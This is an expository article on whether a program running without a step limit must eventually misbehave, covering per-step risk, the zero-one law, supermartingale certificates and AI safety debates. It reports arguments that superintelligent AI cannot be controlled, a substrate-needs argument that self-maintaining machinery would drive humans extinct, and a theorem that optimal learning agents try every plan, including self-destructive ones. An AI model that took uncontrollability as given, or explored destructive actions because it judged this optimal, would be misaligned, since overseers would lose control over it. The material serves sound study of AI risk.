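# Whether a program with unbounded runtime eventually behaves undesirably, and how to define it

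## The question, and the few ideas from probability it needs

A program has unbounded runtime if nobody has set a limit in advance on its number of steps. Operating systems, web servers and power station controllers all work this way, repeating a loop until somebody switches them off. Whether such a program must eventually do something undesirable is a question in probability theory and the theory of computation, and it comes up often in research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Some people argue that any chance of misbehaviour, however small, becomes a certainty given enough time. Others reply that this is mistaken, because an endless series of small chances can add up to very little. The exact question is whether the probability that the program has misbehaved tends to one as its runtime grows without limit.

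### Runs and misbehaviour

A *run* is the whole sequence of states and outputs, finite or endless, that a program goes through in one execution. For a backup program that copies an office's files every night, if each night counts as one step, a run is the sequence of the program's states and outputs night by night. Many runs are possible, because the files change, disks fail, and the program may draw random numbers. Given a probability distribution over the possible runs, we can define the probability that the actual run has a particular feature.

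*Undesired behaviour* is a specified set of runs, and the program misbehaves if its actual run belongs to the set. Computer scientists who verify programs work in much the same way. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) treats a requirement on a program as a set of traces, another word for runs. The requirement "never delete the only good copy" is the set of all runs in which that never happens, and the undesired behaviour is every run outside it. The definition allows no borderline cases, so if the program deletes the copy and recovers it a minute later, somebody has to decide whether that run counts as undesired.

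On the simplest reading of "eventually", a single bad step puts a run in the undesired set. If the backup program deletes the only good copy on night 40, the run is in that set whatever happens afterward. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an acceptable run a "bad prefix", a term it takes from the computer scientists Kupferman and Vardi. "Eventually" can also be read in other ways, such as misbehaving again and again without end, but the single-step reading is the easiest to calculate with.

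The *misbehaviour time*, written τ (tau), is the first step at which undesired behaviour has occurred. In the example, τ is 40. If undesired behaviour never occurs, τ is infinite.

P(τ ≤ n) is the probability that the program has misbehaved by step n. It never falls as n grows, because every run that has misbehaved by step 40 has also misbehaved by step 41. Since it also cannot exceed one, it must approach a limit. That limit is the probability that the program ever misbehaves, because any run that misbehaves does so at some finite step, and the probabilities of τ = 1, τ = 2, τ = 3 and so on add up to the total. Both sides can accept this, but they dispute whether the limit is one. The limit can be less than one even if the probability rises at every step, as in the sequence 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on, which never exceeds one third.

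### The risk at each step

To find the limit, it helps to break the run into steps. The *per-step risk* hₙ is the chance of misbehaving at step n, given no misbehaviour before step n. In symbols, hₙ = P(τ = n | τ ≥ n). To get through n steps without misbehaving, the program must get through the first n − 1 and then through step n as well, so

P(τ > n) = P(τ > n − 1) × (1 − hₙ).

The same rule applies to P(τ > n − 1), and so on back to the start, where P(τ > 0) = 1. The result is the product formula:

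P(τ > n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − hₙ).

Statisticians who study lifetimes call hₙ the hazard and P(τ > n) the survival probability. Breheny's *Survival Data Analysis* gives the same product for lifetimes measured in discrete steps.

The formula resembles the rule for multiplying the chances of independent events, but it holds without independence because each hₙ already takes account of what happened before. Suppose that half of all copies of the backup program are faulty. A sound copy never deletes the files, while a faulty copy deletes them with probability 1/2 every night. The nights are not independent, since a deletion on one night proves that the copy is faulty and makes later deletions more likely. The risks on the first three nights, each given no earlier deletion, are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10. They fall even though neither version of the program changes, because a copy that has behaved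 well for longer is more likely to be sound. The probability of no deletion in three nights is therefore 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 = 9/16. Adding the two cases directly gives the same result, since the copy is sound with probability 1/2, and is faulty but deletes nothing on those nights with probability 1/16.

The risks must be conditional. Suppose the office restores the lost files each morning, so that the accident can happen again. Seen from the first day, every night then has a 1/4 chance of an accident. The chance of ever having one is 1/2, but putting 1/4 into every factor would give (3/4)ⁿ as the chance of no accident in n nights, which shrinks to zero and wrongly implies that an accident is certain.

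*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers can justify the safety of advanced AI systems, warns against a similar shortcut. If each of n AI subsystems independently causes an unacceptable outcome with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The report calls this model inappropriate, partly because developers who see a failed attempt would scrutinize the systems more closely, making the next attempt less likely to succeed. Per-step risks can account for such reactions, because hₙ is the chance that remains at step n, averaged over people's possible responses to earlier near misses.

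### When the limit is one

The product formula leads to a simple test. *The chance of having misbehaved tends to one exactly when some hₙ equals one or the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + ⋯ is infinite.*

If some hₙ equals one, a factor in the product is zero, so the program has certainly misbehaved by step n. That leaves the case where every hₙ is below one.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For every number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x), because the curve e^(−x) bends upwards and the straight line 1 − x touches it from below at x = 0. Using this on each factor gives

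P(τ > n) ≤ e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + ⋯ + hₙ)).

As the sum in the exponent grows without bound, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the survival probability shrinks with it.

Suppose instead that the sum is finite. Then after some step N, the remaining risks add up to at most 1/2. For any a and b between zero and one, (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Repeating the argument for more factors shows that the product is at least one minus the sum of the risks. So a program that has got through step N gets through everything afterwards with probability at least 1/2. The first N factors are all positive, so their product is a positive number c. The probability of surviving a run of any length is therefore at least c/2, and the chance of ever misbehaving is at most 1 − c/2, which is less than 1.

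Mathematicians call risks with a finite sum *summable*. Balázs's *A product-sum lemma* states the test for risks strictly between zero and one that tend to zero. The last condition does not limit the test's use here, because risks that do not tend to zero always have an infinite sum.

*Survival Models*, Rodríguez's Princeton course notes, gives a version for continuous time, with an integral in place of the sum. He points out that an event is certain only if the cumulative risk grows without limit, and that many events, such as marrying or leaving a job, are not certain. For such events the waiting time can be infinite and has no meaningful average, but the per-step risks and survival probabilities still make sense. *Lecture 2*, from a course on survival analysis, assumes that the survival probability tends to zero and deduces that the total hazard is infinite. That assumption is safe for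 human lifetimes, since everybody dies, but for a program it would presuppose that undesirable behavior eventually occurs, which is the question in dispute.

### Three programs

Suppose the first program has a 1% risk of misbehaving at every step. The probability that it gets through n steps without misbehaving is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that it has misbehaved passes one half at step 69, reaches 63% by step 100, and approaches one as n grows. The sum of the risks is infinite, and the average wait until the first misbehavior is 100 steps.

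The second program draws a ball from an urn at each step and misbehaves if the ball is black. The urn starts with one black ball and one white ball, and after each draw the program puts the ball back and adds another white one. The risk at step n is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero, and the survival probability is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ⋯ × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Survival tends to zero here too. The risks 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ⋯ have an infinite sum, as grouping makes plain: 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, the next four terms together exceed 1/2, the next eight do as well, and so on for ever. So a risk that dwindles to nothing can still make misbehaviour certain. This program has another odd feature, which is that its average misbehaviour time is infinite even though τ is finite with probability one.

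The third program draws from two such urns at every step, independently, and misbehaves only if both balls are black. Its risk is 1/(n + 1)². Each factor in the product is 1 − 1/(n + 1)² = n(n + 2)/(n + 1)², and after cancelling

P(τ > n) = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)).

This is 3/4 after the first step and falls towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. The risks 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ⋯ add up to only about 0.645.

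The chance of having misbehaved by a given step is as follows.

| Risk at step n | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 1/(n + 1) | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 25% | 45.5% | 49.5% | 49.95% | 50% |

The limit of 50% depends on the early steps, when most of the risk occurs. If each urn starts with 100 white balls, the chance of ever misbehaving drops to 1/101, or about 1%. For the program with a single urn, starting with 100 white balls only delays the misbehaviour, and the limit is still 100%.

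### "Almost surely" and "in every run"

An event happens *almost surely* if it happens with probability one, which still allows exceptions of total probability zero. For example, if a program tosses a fair coin at every step and heads counts as misbehaviour, the chance of no misbehaviour in n steps is 1/2ⁿ. This tends to zero as n grows, so the program almost surely misbehaves eventually. Tails for ever is still as possible as any other infinite sequence of tosses, since each sequence has probability zero and one of them has to happen.

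So "this program misbehaves almost surely" is a weaker claim than "this program misbehaves in every run". Describing one endless run in which nothing goes wrong refutes only the stronger claim.

The phrase also causes trouble in the other direction. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each change. He requires the gate's probabilities of accepting an unsafe change to have a finite sum over all steps. He correctly says in the introduction that this gives a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change. But in his formal definition, he calls the system "almost surely safe over infinitely many steps" because the infinite product is greater than zero. Almost sure safety would require the product to equal one, and a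 product greater than zero may be 1/2, as with the two urns, or one in a million. A finite sum does guarantee that the gate almost surely accepts only finitely many unsafe changes, but even one may be too many.

An *unbounded* run has no length limit fixed in advance but may end, while an *endless* run never ends. For example, a program that tosses a coin until the first heads and then halts has unbounded runs that almost surely end. If a program halts before it misbehaves, τ is infinite, so a rule for stopping can change whether the program eventually misbehaves.

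### Three views and four points of dispute

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is a well-known defender of the view that misbehaviour is certain in the long run. He wrote in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018) that "Every security system will eventually fail", and in an interview with Info-Tech Research Group he compared lasting control over a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. Others hold that the probability of misbehaviour can stay below one forever, because a good design can keep the sum of the per-step risks finite, or even make every risk zero. One example is the gate Scrivens describes, which accepts a change only after proving it safe. Still others treat the question as one of logic that no general method can answer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows, for example, that when proposed changes to a program may refer to themselves,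 no checking procedure that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else.

Much of the disagreement is about four points. The first is which behaviour counts as undesired, because misbehaviour is easy to prove if the definition covers a broad enough set of runs. The second is where the probability comes from, since a program that uses no randomness has only one run on a given input. The third is when the run ends, since a program that stops after a million steps faces only the risk from those steps. The fourth is how the per-step risk changes, and whether anything in practice can make it fall fast enough, for long enough, to keep the sum of the risks finite.

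## The view that misbehaviour is certain in the long run

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy claims that controlling superintelligent AI is impossible, comparing it to building a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of physics rule out because it would run for ever without a source of energy. In 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how likely such AI was to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. He answered that controlling it is like building a "perpetual safety machine" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He said its developers would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug, on the first try, and it would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. In September 2026 he repeated the comparison on another podcast, The Great Simplification, adding that even one mistake would be too many, however much the AI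 improved itself and whoever attacked it.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the arguments of Fridman's guests into separate premises. In their reconstruction, Yampolskiy notes that AI systems keep learning, and expects them eventually to modify themselves and encounter hostile people. He adds that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it. A self-modifying program can also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee covers them. Koçak and colleagues supply a premise he left unstated, that nobody has ever built a complex software system and kept it free of bugs indefinitely.

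They attribute to him the conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which is weaker than saying that the system will fail. For example, an office whose backup program has an even chance of being faulty cannot guarantee that its files are safe, but the chance of ever losing them is only 1/2. The premise about verification also doesn't show that the system will fail, because a program may be safe even if nobody can prove it.

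In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) applies his argument to the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, rather than to every program. He argues that the best available outcome in that case is "safer AI", which is never 100% safe. He calls the control of deterministic systems "theoretically solvable", and says that people can verify and fully control a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe.

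*Designing for perpetual control* develops the comparison with perpetual motion. A motion machine runs down because it loses energy to its surroundings. A machine that never stops learning would keep running, but its contact with the world would gradually weaken its tendency to behave as its engineers intended. The essay also considers whether such a machine must eventually become unsafe if only a tiny fraction of its possible sequences of modifications are safe. The answer depends on how likely each sequence is, which the fraction alone does not determine. For example, almost all orderings of a list of names are non-alphabetical, but a sorting program produces the alphabetical one every time.

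The comparison also lacks a counterpart to the conservation of energy, a law that applies to every machine regardless of design. One reader of the essay pointed out that the same logic applies to humanity, which is also a perpetual learning machine. If the argument is sound, human civilisation will eventually end in disaster too, with or without AI.

### Herd's answer

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He was answering an online question about whether alignment is impossible even in theory, given that tests cover only a limited time and range of situations. The questioner noted that gravity has worked every year so far, but that this record is equally consistent with gravity failing next year. Herd replied that permanent alignment is impossible in the limit, because anything that can happen eventually will. He said even a godlike intelligence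 that wanted to keep its goals could change them by accident. This did not alarm him, since the accident might take far longer to happen than the universe will last.

This view is false as a general rule. The program that draws from two urns can draw two black balls at any step, yet half of its runs never do. Herd's rule needs a further condition, and so does Yampolskiy's argument if it is to show that failure is certain.

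### Substrate-needs convergence

Remmelt Ellen, who organises research projects on AI safety, and his mentor Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design, give a reason to expect that the danger will not lessen over time. They call their argument *substrate-needs convergence*. The substrate is the material a machine is made of, and the argument concerns machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without human help.

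1. Every physical part wears out, so the machinery has to keep making replacements. It also keeps learning new code. Its population of parts and programs therefore never stops changing.
2. These components affect their surroundings in countless ways, and some of the effects happen to help the same components last longer or multiply.
3. Components with such effects become more common. This is natural selection, and it works whether or not anybody intends it.
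4. A control system inside the machinery can detect, model and correct only a small part of these effects, while selection acts on all of them.
5. Artificial components need conditions that humans cannot survive. Factories make computer chips at extremely high temperatures, for example, and hardware can tolerate toxic chemicals and a lack of oxygen.

Ellen and Landry conclude that the machinery would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals its designers gave it. Ellen writes that the probability of human extinction converges on certainty, and reports Landry's estimate that the process would take less than 500 years.

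In the discussion that followed, the main critic agreed that the pressure is real but saw no proof that it must overcome every opposing pressure. The critic gave the examples of parents toilet-training their children and Hindus in India continuing to treat cows as sacred although they could eat them. A machine civilisation might keep a similar rule about the Earth, backed by many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. The critic added that it is easy to describe simple artificial worlds in which a control system succeeds, so logic alone cannot show that it must fail in the real world.

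Ellen replied that children evolved to depend on adults, and that cows need much the same environment as humans, whereas self-sufficient machinery would not depend on people at all. He argued that restraint would have to hold in practically every part of the machine population, because a few exceptions could kill everyone. Redundant safeguards work in aircraft, he said, because engineers know what they have to protect and conditions are stable, but learning machinery would keep changing in ways that its original safeguards did not cover. He relied mostly on the fourth premise, that only a tiny share of the effects that selection acts on can be controlled.

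That premise does not establish the conclusion by itself. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without tracking individual air molecules, because it only has to control an average. Ellen gives the right test elsewhere, which is whether more control is possible than is necessary. The fourth premise does little to establish how much is necessary. Another reader of the exchange thought Ellen had asserted, more than proved, that evolution would overwhelm any control.

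Ellen also led a project with Landry and the futures researcher Anders Sandberg to supply the missing proof. In Sandberg's toy model, functions on strings of zeros and ones stand in for the AI and for the system meant to control it. Each function has a circuit complexity, the number of elementary logic operations needed to compute it, and a "hashiness", how thoroughly it mixes up its input. If a function is very hashy, changing one digit of the input scrambles the whole output. The team set out to prove that no control system can keep the output within desired limits if the AI is complex enough. A further proof would have to show that the uncontrolled effects converge on human extinction, since a lack of control does not by itself make disaster certain.

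The team planned to draft a paper within about six months, but does not appear to have published such a theorem by December 2026. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification in September that he too was still trying to publish more proofs.

### The zero-one law

A proof of certainty does exist for programs that meet one condition. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983), in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, studied programs that run side by side and make random choices. They wanted to know when such programs almost surely reach a goal, such as finishing their work. Morgan (1996), in *Proof rules for probabilistic loops*, credits them with a *zero-one law* and restates it for programs that repeat a loop. The mathematics is the same if the "goal" is something that everybody wants to avoid:

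*If the chance of eventually misbehaving is at least some fixed number ε > 0 from every state that the program can reach without having misbehaved, then the program almost surely misbehaves.*

A state here includes everything in the program and its surroundings that affects the chances of what happens next. The number ε (epsilon) is a lower bound on the risk. It can be as small as one in a billion, as long as it is the same for every state.

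For the proof, let q(s) be the chance that the program never misbehaves, starting from state s. Because of the floor, q(s) is at most 1 − ε for every state s that the program can reach without misbehaving.

Now pick any number of steps n, and write Pₛ(τ > n) for the chance of getting through n steps from s without misbehaving. A program that never misbehaves has to get through those n steps, and then never misbehave from whatever state it has reached by then. Whichever state that is, the chance of never misbehaving from there is at most 1 − ε. So

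q(s) ≤ (1 − ε) × Pₛ(τ > n).

This holds for every n. As n grows, Pₛ(τ > n) falls towards the chance of never misbehaving at all, which is q(s) itself. Therefore

q(s) ≤ (1 − ε) × q(s).

If ε is 0.01, for instance, q(s) is at most 99% of itself. The only probability with that property is zero. So the chance of never misbehaving is zero from every such state, including the program's starting state.

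The law gets its name from this jump. The lowest chance of eventual misbehaviour, taken over all the states, is either zero or one and cannot lie in between. (Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since a set of infinitely many chances may have no lowest member.)

Morgan stresses that the floor applies to the chance of *eventual* escape from a set of states. A floor under the chance of escape at the next step would be a much stronger condition and would make the result obvious. Suppose the backup program runs a risky clean-up on the first of each month and is safe on every other night. The risk on the next night is then usually zero, so it has no floor above zero. But if each clean-up has a 1% chance of deleting the only good copy, the chance of a deletion within the next 31 nights is at least 1% on any date, so the law applies.

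### Programs with finitely many states

Suppose a program has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that from every state some route of positive probability leads to misbehaviour. Then the chance of misbehaving within some fixed number of steps has a positive lower bound that holds from every state. To find it, take the shortest such route from each state, and let N be the length of the longest of these. From every state, the program has a positive chance of misbehaving within N steps. The smallest of these chances, ε, is the lower bound, and it is positive because there are only finitely many of them. This reasoning fails with infinitely many states, since chances such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are all positive but have no positive lower bound.

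The floor also gives a bound on the waiting time. Divide the run into blocks of N steps. Whatever state the program is in when a block begins, it gets through that block without misbehaving with probability at most 1 − ε. Its chance of getting through k blocks is therefore

P(τ > kN) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏ,

which tends to zero as k grows.

The average wait equals P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + P(τ > 2) and so on, because a run that misbehaves at step 5 contributes to exactly five of these terms. Each block has N terms. Those in the opening block are at most 1, those in the next at most 1 − ε, then (1 − ε)², and so on. The total is at most

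N × (1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + ⋯) = N/ε.

For the monthly clean-up, N is 31 and ε is 0.01. The chance of getting through 3,100 nights without a deletion is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the average wait for one is at most 3,100 nights.

Hart and colleagues noticed that in the finite case, whether an outcome is certain depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Reducing the risk of a deletion at each clean-up from 1% to one in a billion makes the wait ten million times longer, but a deletion is still certain eventually.

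The corollary applies to a computer with faulty hardware. Suppose a machine has M bits of memory, which hold both its program and its data. After each step, noise flips every bit independently with some probability p, where 0 < p ≤ 1/2. To produce a given arrangement of the memory that makes the machine misbehave, the noise must flip certain bits and leave the others alone. Each bit ends up as required with probability at least p, because the chance of not flipping, 1 − p, is at least p. So from any arrangement of the memory, the chance of reaching the bad one at the next step is at least pᴹ. This is the floor the corollary needs, with N = 1, so the machine almost surely misbehaves.

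This holds however well the program is written, because the noise can rewrite the program itself. Error-correcting codes cannot protect a machine of fixed size forever, because the bits that store the corrections can flip too. A machine that keeps adding redundant memory has no fixed M, so the corollary does not cover it.

The bound on the average wait can be enormous. For a machine with only ten bits and p equal to one in a thousand, it is 10³⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, that is about 30 trillion years, or more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. If flipping one particular bit is enough to cause misbehaviour, the bound falls to about 1,000 steps. The corollary makes misbehaviour certain in both cases but hardly restricts when it will happen.

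### Possible at every step is not enough

These proofs depend on the floor, which has to hold from every state the program can reach. It is easy to confuse this with the weaker premise that misbehaviour is possible at every step. The two-urn program satisfies only the weaker premise. Its chance of never misbehaving is 1/2, and its chance of getting through the first n − 1 steps without misbehaving is (n + 1)/(2n). Dividing the first by the second gives n/(n + 1), the chance that a program that has got that far never misbehaves afterwards. Its chance of ever drawing two black balls is therefore 1/(n + 1) just before step n. This is 1/2 at the start, 1/101 before step 100, and about one in a million before step 1,000,000. The chance never reaches zero, but it eventually falls below any fixed positive ε.

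The risk can also lose its minimum above zero if the program can enter even one permanently safe state. Suppose that on any night the backup program might permanently lose its permission to delete files. After that its risk is zero, and some runs will reach this state before anything goes wrong.

McIver and Morgan (2016) explain in *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* that the law remains true for programs with infinitely many states. Its condition becomes harder to check, however, and the outcome can now depend on the sizes of the probabilities. In one of their examples, a walker who steps towards zero with probability 1/3 and away from it with probability 2/3 may never reach it.

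So Herd's rule is correct for a finite machine whose noise never changes. Yampolskiy's case is harder to judge. Hostile people who never give up, and who always have some minimum chance of success, would keep the risk above a fixed floor. The history of buggy software shows that complex programs have gone wrong, but not that their risk must stay above such a floor. The finite memory of real computers does not help this case much either, because the state has to include the computer's surroundings, and the chances of moving between states change as its owners replace hardware, repair faults and learn about attacks. Ellen and Landry's answer to this is Ellen's claim that a system can control a smaller share of its effects as it grows more complex. A floor would be plausible if that were true and the uncontrolled effects were dangerous enough, but they have not proved this.

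### An agent that has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a result of this kind for programs that learn by trial and error. At each step their agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between zero and one. This continues for ever without restarts, so some mistakes may be permanent. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and it can rule out in advance only those whose probabilities no computer could calculate.

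The agent's *value* at step t is the average reward it can expect from then on, with weights γₜ, γₜ₊₁ and so on that determine how much each future reward counts:

V = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + ⋯] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + ⋯).

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value almost surely tends to zero. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the best possible value is the best achievable from the agent's current position. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap is already doing as well as it can.

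The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to its maximum of one. Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some situation the agent could recognise recurs for ever, and some plan of fixed length, started there, would cause the event with probability at least a fixed ε > 0. Under these assumptions, they prove that every event almost surely either happens or stops being *accessible infinitely often*.

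The paper's title comes from applying this to the agent's destruction. Either the agent is eventually destroyed, or after some point it no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with any fixed chance of success. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. They accept that the word does not suit a program that only plays chess.

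The proof depends on showing that the agent tries everything. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, but he never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to.

Suppose an agent takes a certain action three times in a recurring situation and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the true one, except that taking the action a fourth time brings maximal rewards for ever. The agent never sees anything that distinguishes the two environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, a fourth attempt would be worth one every time the situation recurs, but the agent's value stays below one by some margin, because the true environment offers no such rewards. The gap between these values never closes,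 so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

The same reasoning rules out stopping after any other number of attempts, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans one step at a time. So if the situation keeps recurring, optimality requires the agent to carry out every computable plan from it infinitely often. By the definition of accessibility, one of these plans leads to destruction with probability at least ε. The chance of surviving m separate attempts at it is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

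They prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap tends to zero only on average. For these agents, every event almost surely either happens or stops being accessible from situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency. The best-known asymptotically optimal agents explore in this reckless way even in environments that contain a heaven.

The theorem applies to more than the destruction of the agent. For example, a backup program that learned in this way would almost surely delete the only good copy at some point, unless it first lost the means to do so.

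How much this matters in practice depends on whether anyone needs an agent that becomes optimal everywhere. Cohen presented the result in a post called *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A reader objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that a good policy exists for the true environment, but that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

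The theorem does not apply to an agent that forgoes some knowledge. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always maximises its expected reward given its beliefs, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to it always giving 0. With future rewards discounted by 10% per step, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying.

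The researchers also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, who may be a human. The probability that it hands over to the mentor tends to zero, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. It does not explore recklessly itself, but it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

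## The view that the probability can stay below one for ever

A program may be able to fail from every state it reaches and still have a good chance of never failing. Defenders of this view accept the zero-one law, but point out that some programs, such as the one with two urns, do not meet its condition. That program gets safer as it adds white balls. Whether a program ever misbehaves can also remain uncertain when the odds at each step never change.

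### A growing margin of safety

Suppose the backup program starts with ten good copies of the office's files. Each night it gains a copy with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4, independently of other nights. It misbehaves if it loses its last copy. However many copies it has, a long enough run of losses would leave none, so misbehaviour is always possible.

Let r be the chance that the program ever has one copy fewer than it has now. This chance doesn't depend on how many copies there are, because the odds are the same every night. The program may lose a copy on the next night, with probability 0.4. Otherwise it gains one, and must then drop by one copy twice, which has probability r². So

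r = 0.4 + 0.6r².

The solutions are r = 1 and r = 2/3. To see which is right, let rₙ be the chance of dropping by one copy within n nights. Clearly r₀ = 0. Dropping by two copies within n nights requires two single drops that each take at most n nights, so

rₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.4 + 0.6rₙ².

If rₙ is at most 2/3, the right-hand side is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9 = 2/3. So rₙ never exceeds 2/3, and neither does its limit r. Therefore r = 2/3.

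To lose all ten copies, the program has to drop by one copy ten times. The chance that it ever does so is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. If it starts with 20 copies, the chance is about one in 3,300.

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give the same formula in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* for a gambler in debt to a casino. The gambler wins each one-dollar bet with probability (1 − ε)/2, and the chance of ever clearing a debt of w dollars is ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ʷ. With ε = 0.2, this is (2/3)ʷ. In their example, a solvent gambler bets on a fair coin and almost surely falls into debt, although the average wait is infinite. The backup program would also almost surely lose everything if gains and losses were equally likely. If gains had probability 0.51 and losses 0.49, its chance of ever losing all ten copies would be 67%.

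So this program is another exception to Herd's rule. The zero-one law does not apply to it, because the chance of ever losing every copy, starting from d copies, is (2/3)ᵈ, which falls below any fixed positive number as d grows.

### Certificates

Few programs have such simple odds. For more complicated ones, a *certificate* can put a limit on the chance of ever misbehaving without anybody having to calculate that chance exactly. A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state of the program and has three properties:

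1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every state where the program has misbehaved.
3. In every other state that the program can reach, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

If such a function exists, the chance of ever misbehaving is at most V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

To prove this, imagine writing down V after every step, but keeping the number fixed from the moment the program misbehaves. Mathematicians call this a stopped process. Let Yₙ be the number after n steps. Before misbehaviour, its expected value cannot rise, by property 3. After misbehaviour it doesn't change at all. So the average of Yₙ over all runs is at most V(s₀). But Yₙ is at least 1 in every run that has misbehaved by step n, and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least P(τ ≤ n). Therefore

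P(τ ≤ n) ≤ E[Yₙ] ≤ V(s₀).

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the chance of ever misbehaving has the same limit.

A *supermartingale* is a sequence of random numbers whose expected next value never exceeds the current one. The result is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which implies, for example, that a gambler who starts with one dollar, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c dollars.

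For the backup program, the function V = (2/3)ᵈ works, where d is the number of copies. It equals 1 when no copies remain, and its expected value after the next night is

0.6 × (2/3)ᵈ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ᵈ⁻¹ = (2/3)ᵈ × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ᵈ.

The certificate therefore gives the limit (2/3)¹⁰, which is the exact chance.

A less precise certificate can be more useful. The function (3/4)ᵈ gives a looser limit of 5.6%, but it can be used without knowing the exact chance of gaining a copy. That chance can even change from night to night, as long as it never falls below 4/7, or about 57%.

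Engineers call similar functions *barrier certificates*. Calculating the exact probability of staying safe usually takes too much computing, but a certificate gives a lower bound on it with much less (*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate*, 2025). Such guarantees hold only if the function meets the right conditions. A 2021 paper on control systems claimed that functions meeting a certain condition guarantee safety with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) used a toy example to show that this theorem was false, then modified the condition to obtain a guarantee that does hold.

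### Programs with limited room

If a program has finitely many states and can reach misbehaviour from all of them, no certificate can show that its chance of misbehaving is below one. Let m be the lowest value of V over all the states, and suppose that m is less than 1. In a state where V = m, the program has not yet misbehaved, because V would then be at least 1. After the next step, the average of V is at most m, and no state has a value below m, so V must equal m again, as it must after every later step. A program that started in this state could therefore never misbehave, which contradicts the assumption. So V is at least 1 everywhere, and the bound it gives is no lower than one. This argument fails with unlimited copies, because (2/3)ᵈ has no lowest value.

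Real offices have limited storage. Suppose there is room for only 50 copies, and a gain changes nothing when the storage is full. The program will then almost surely lose every copy eventually. Starting from ten copies, this takes about 9.4 billion nights on average, or 26 million years.

For a shorter period, a weaker kind of certificate is enough. If the expected value of V can rise by at most c at each step, the same proof gives

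P(τ ≤ n) ≤ V(s₀) + cn.

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* reports that most research on verifying that random systems are safe uses certificates of this general type. In the office with room for 50 copies, the expected value of (2/3)ᵈ can rise only when the storage is full, and then by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. So the chance of losing everything within a million nights, or 2,700 years, is less than 1.8%.

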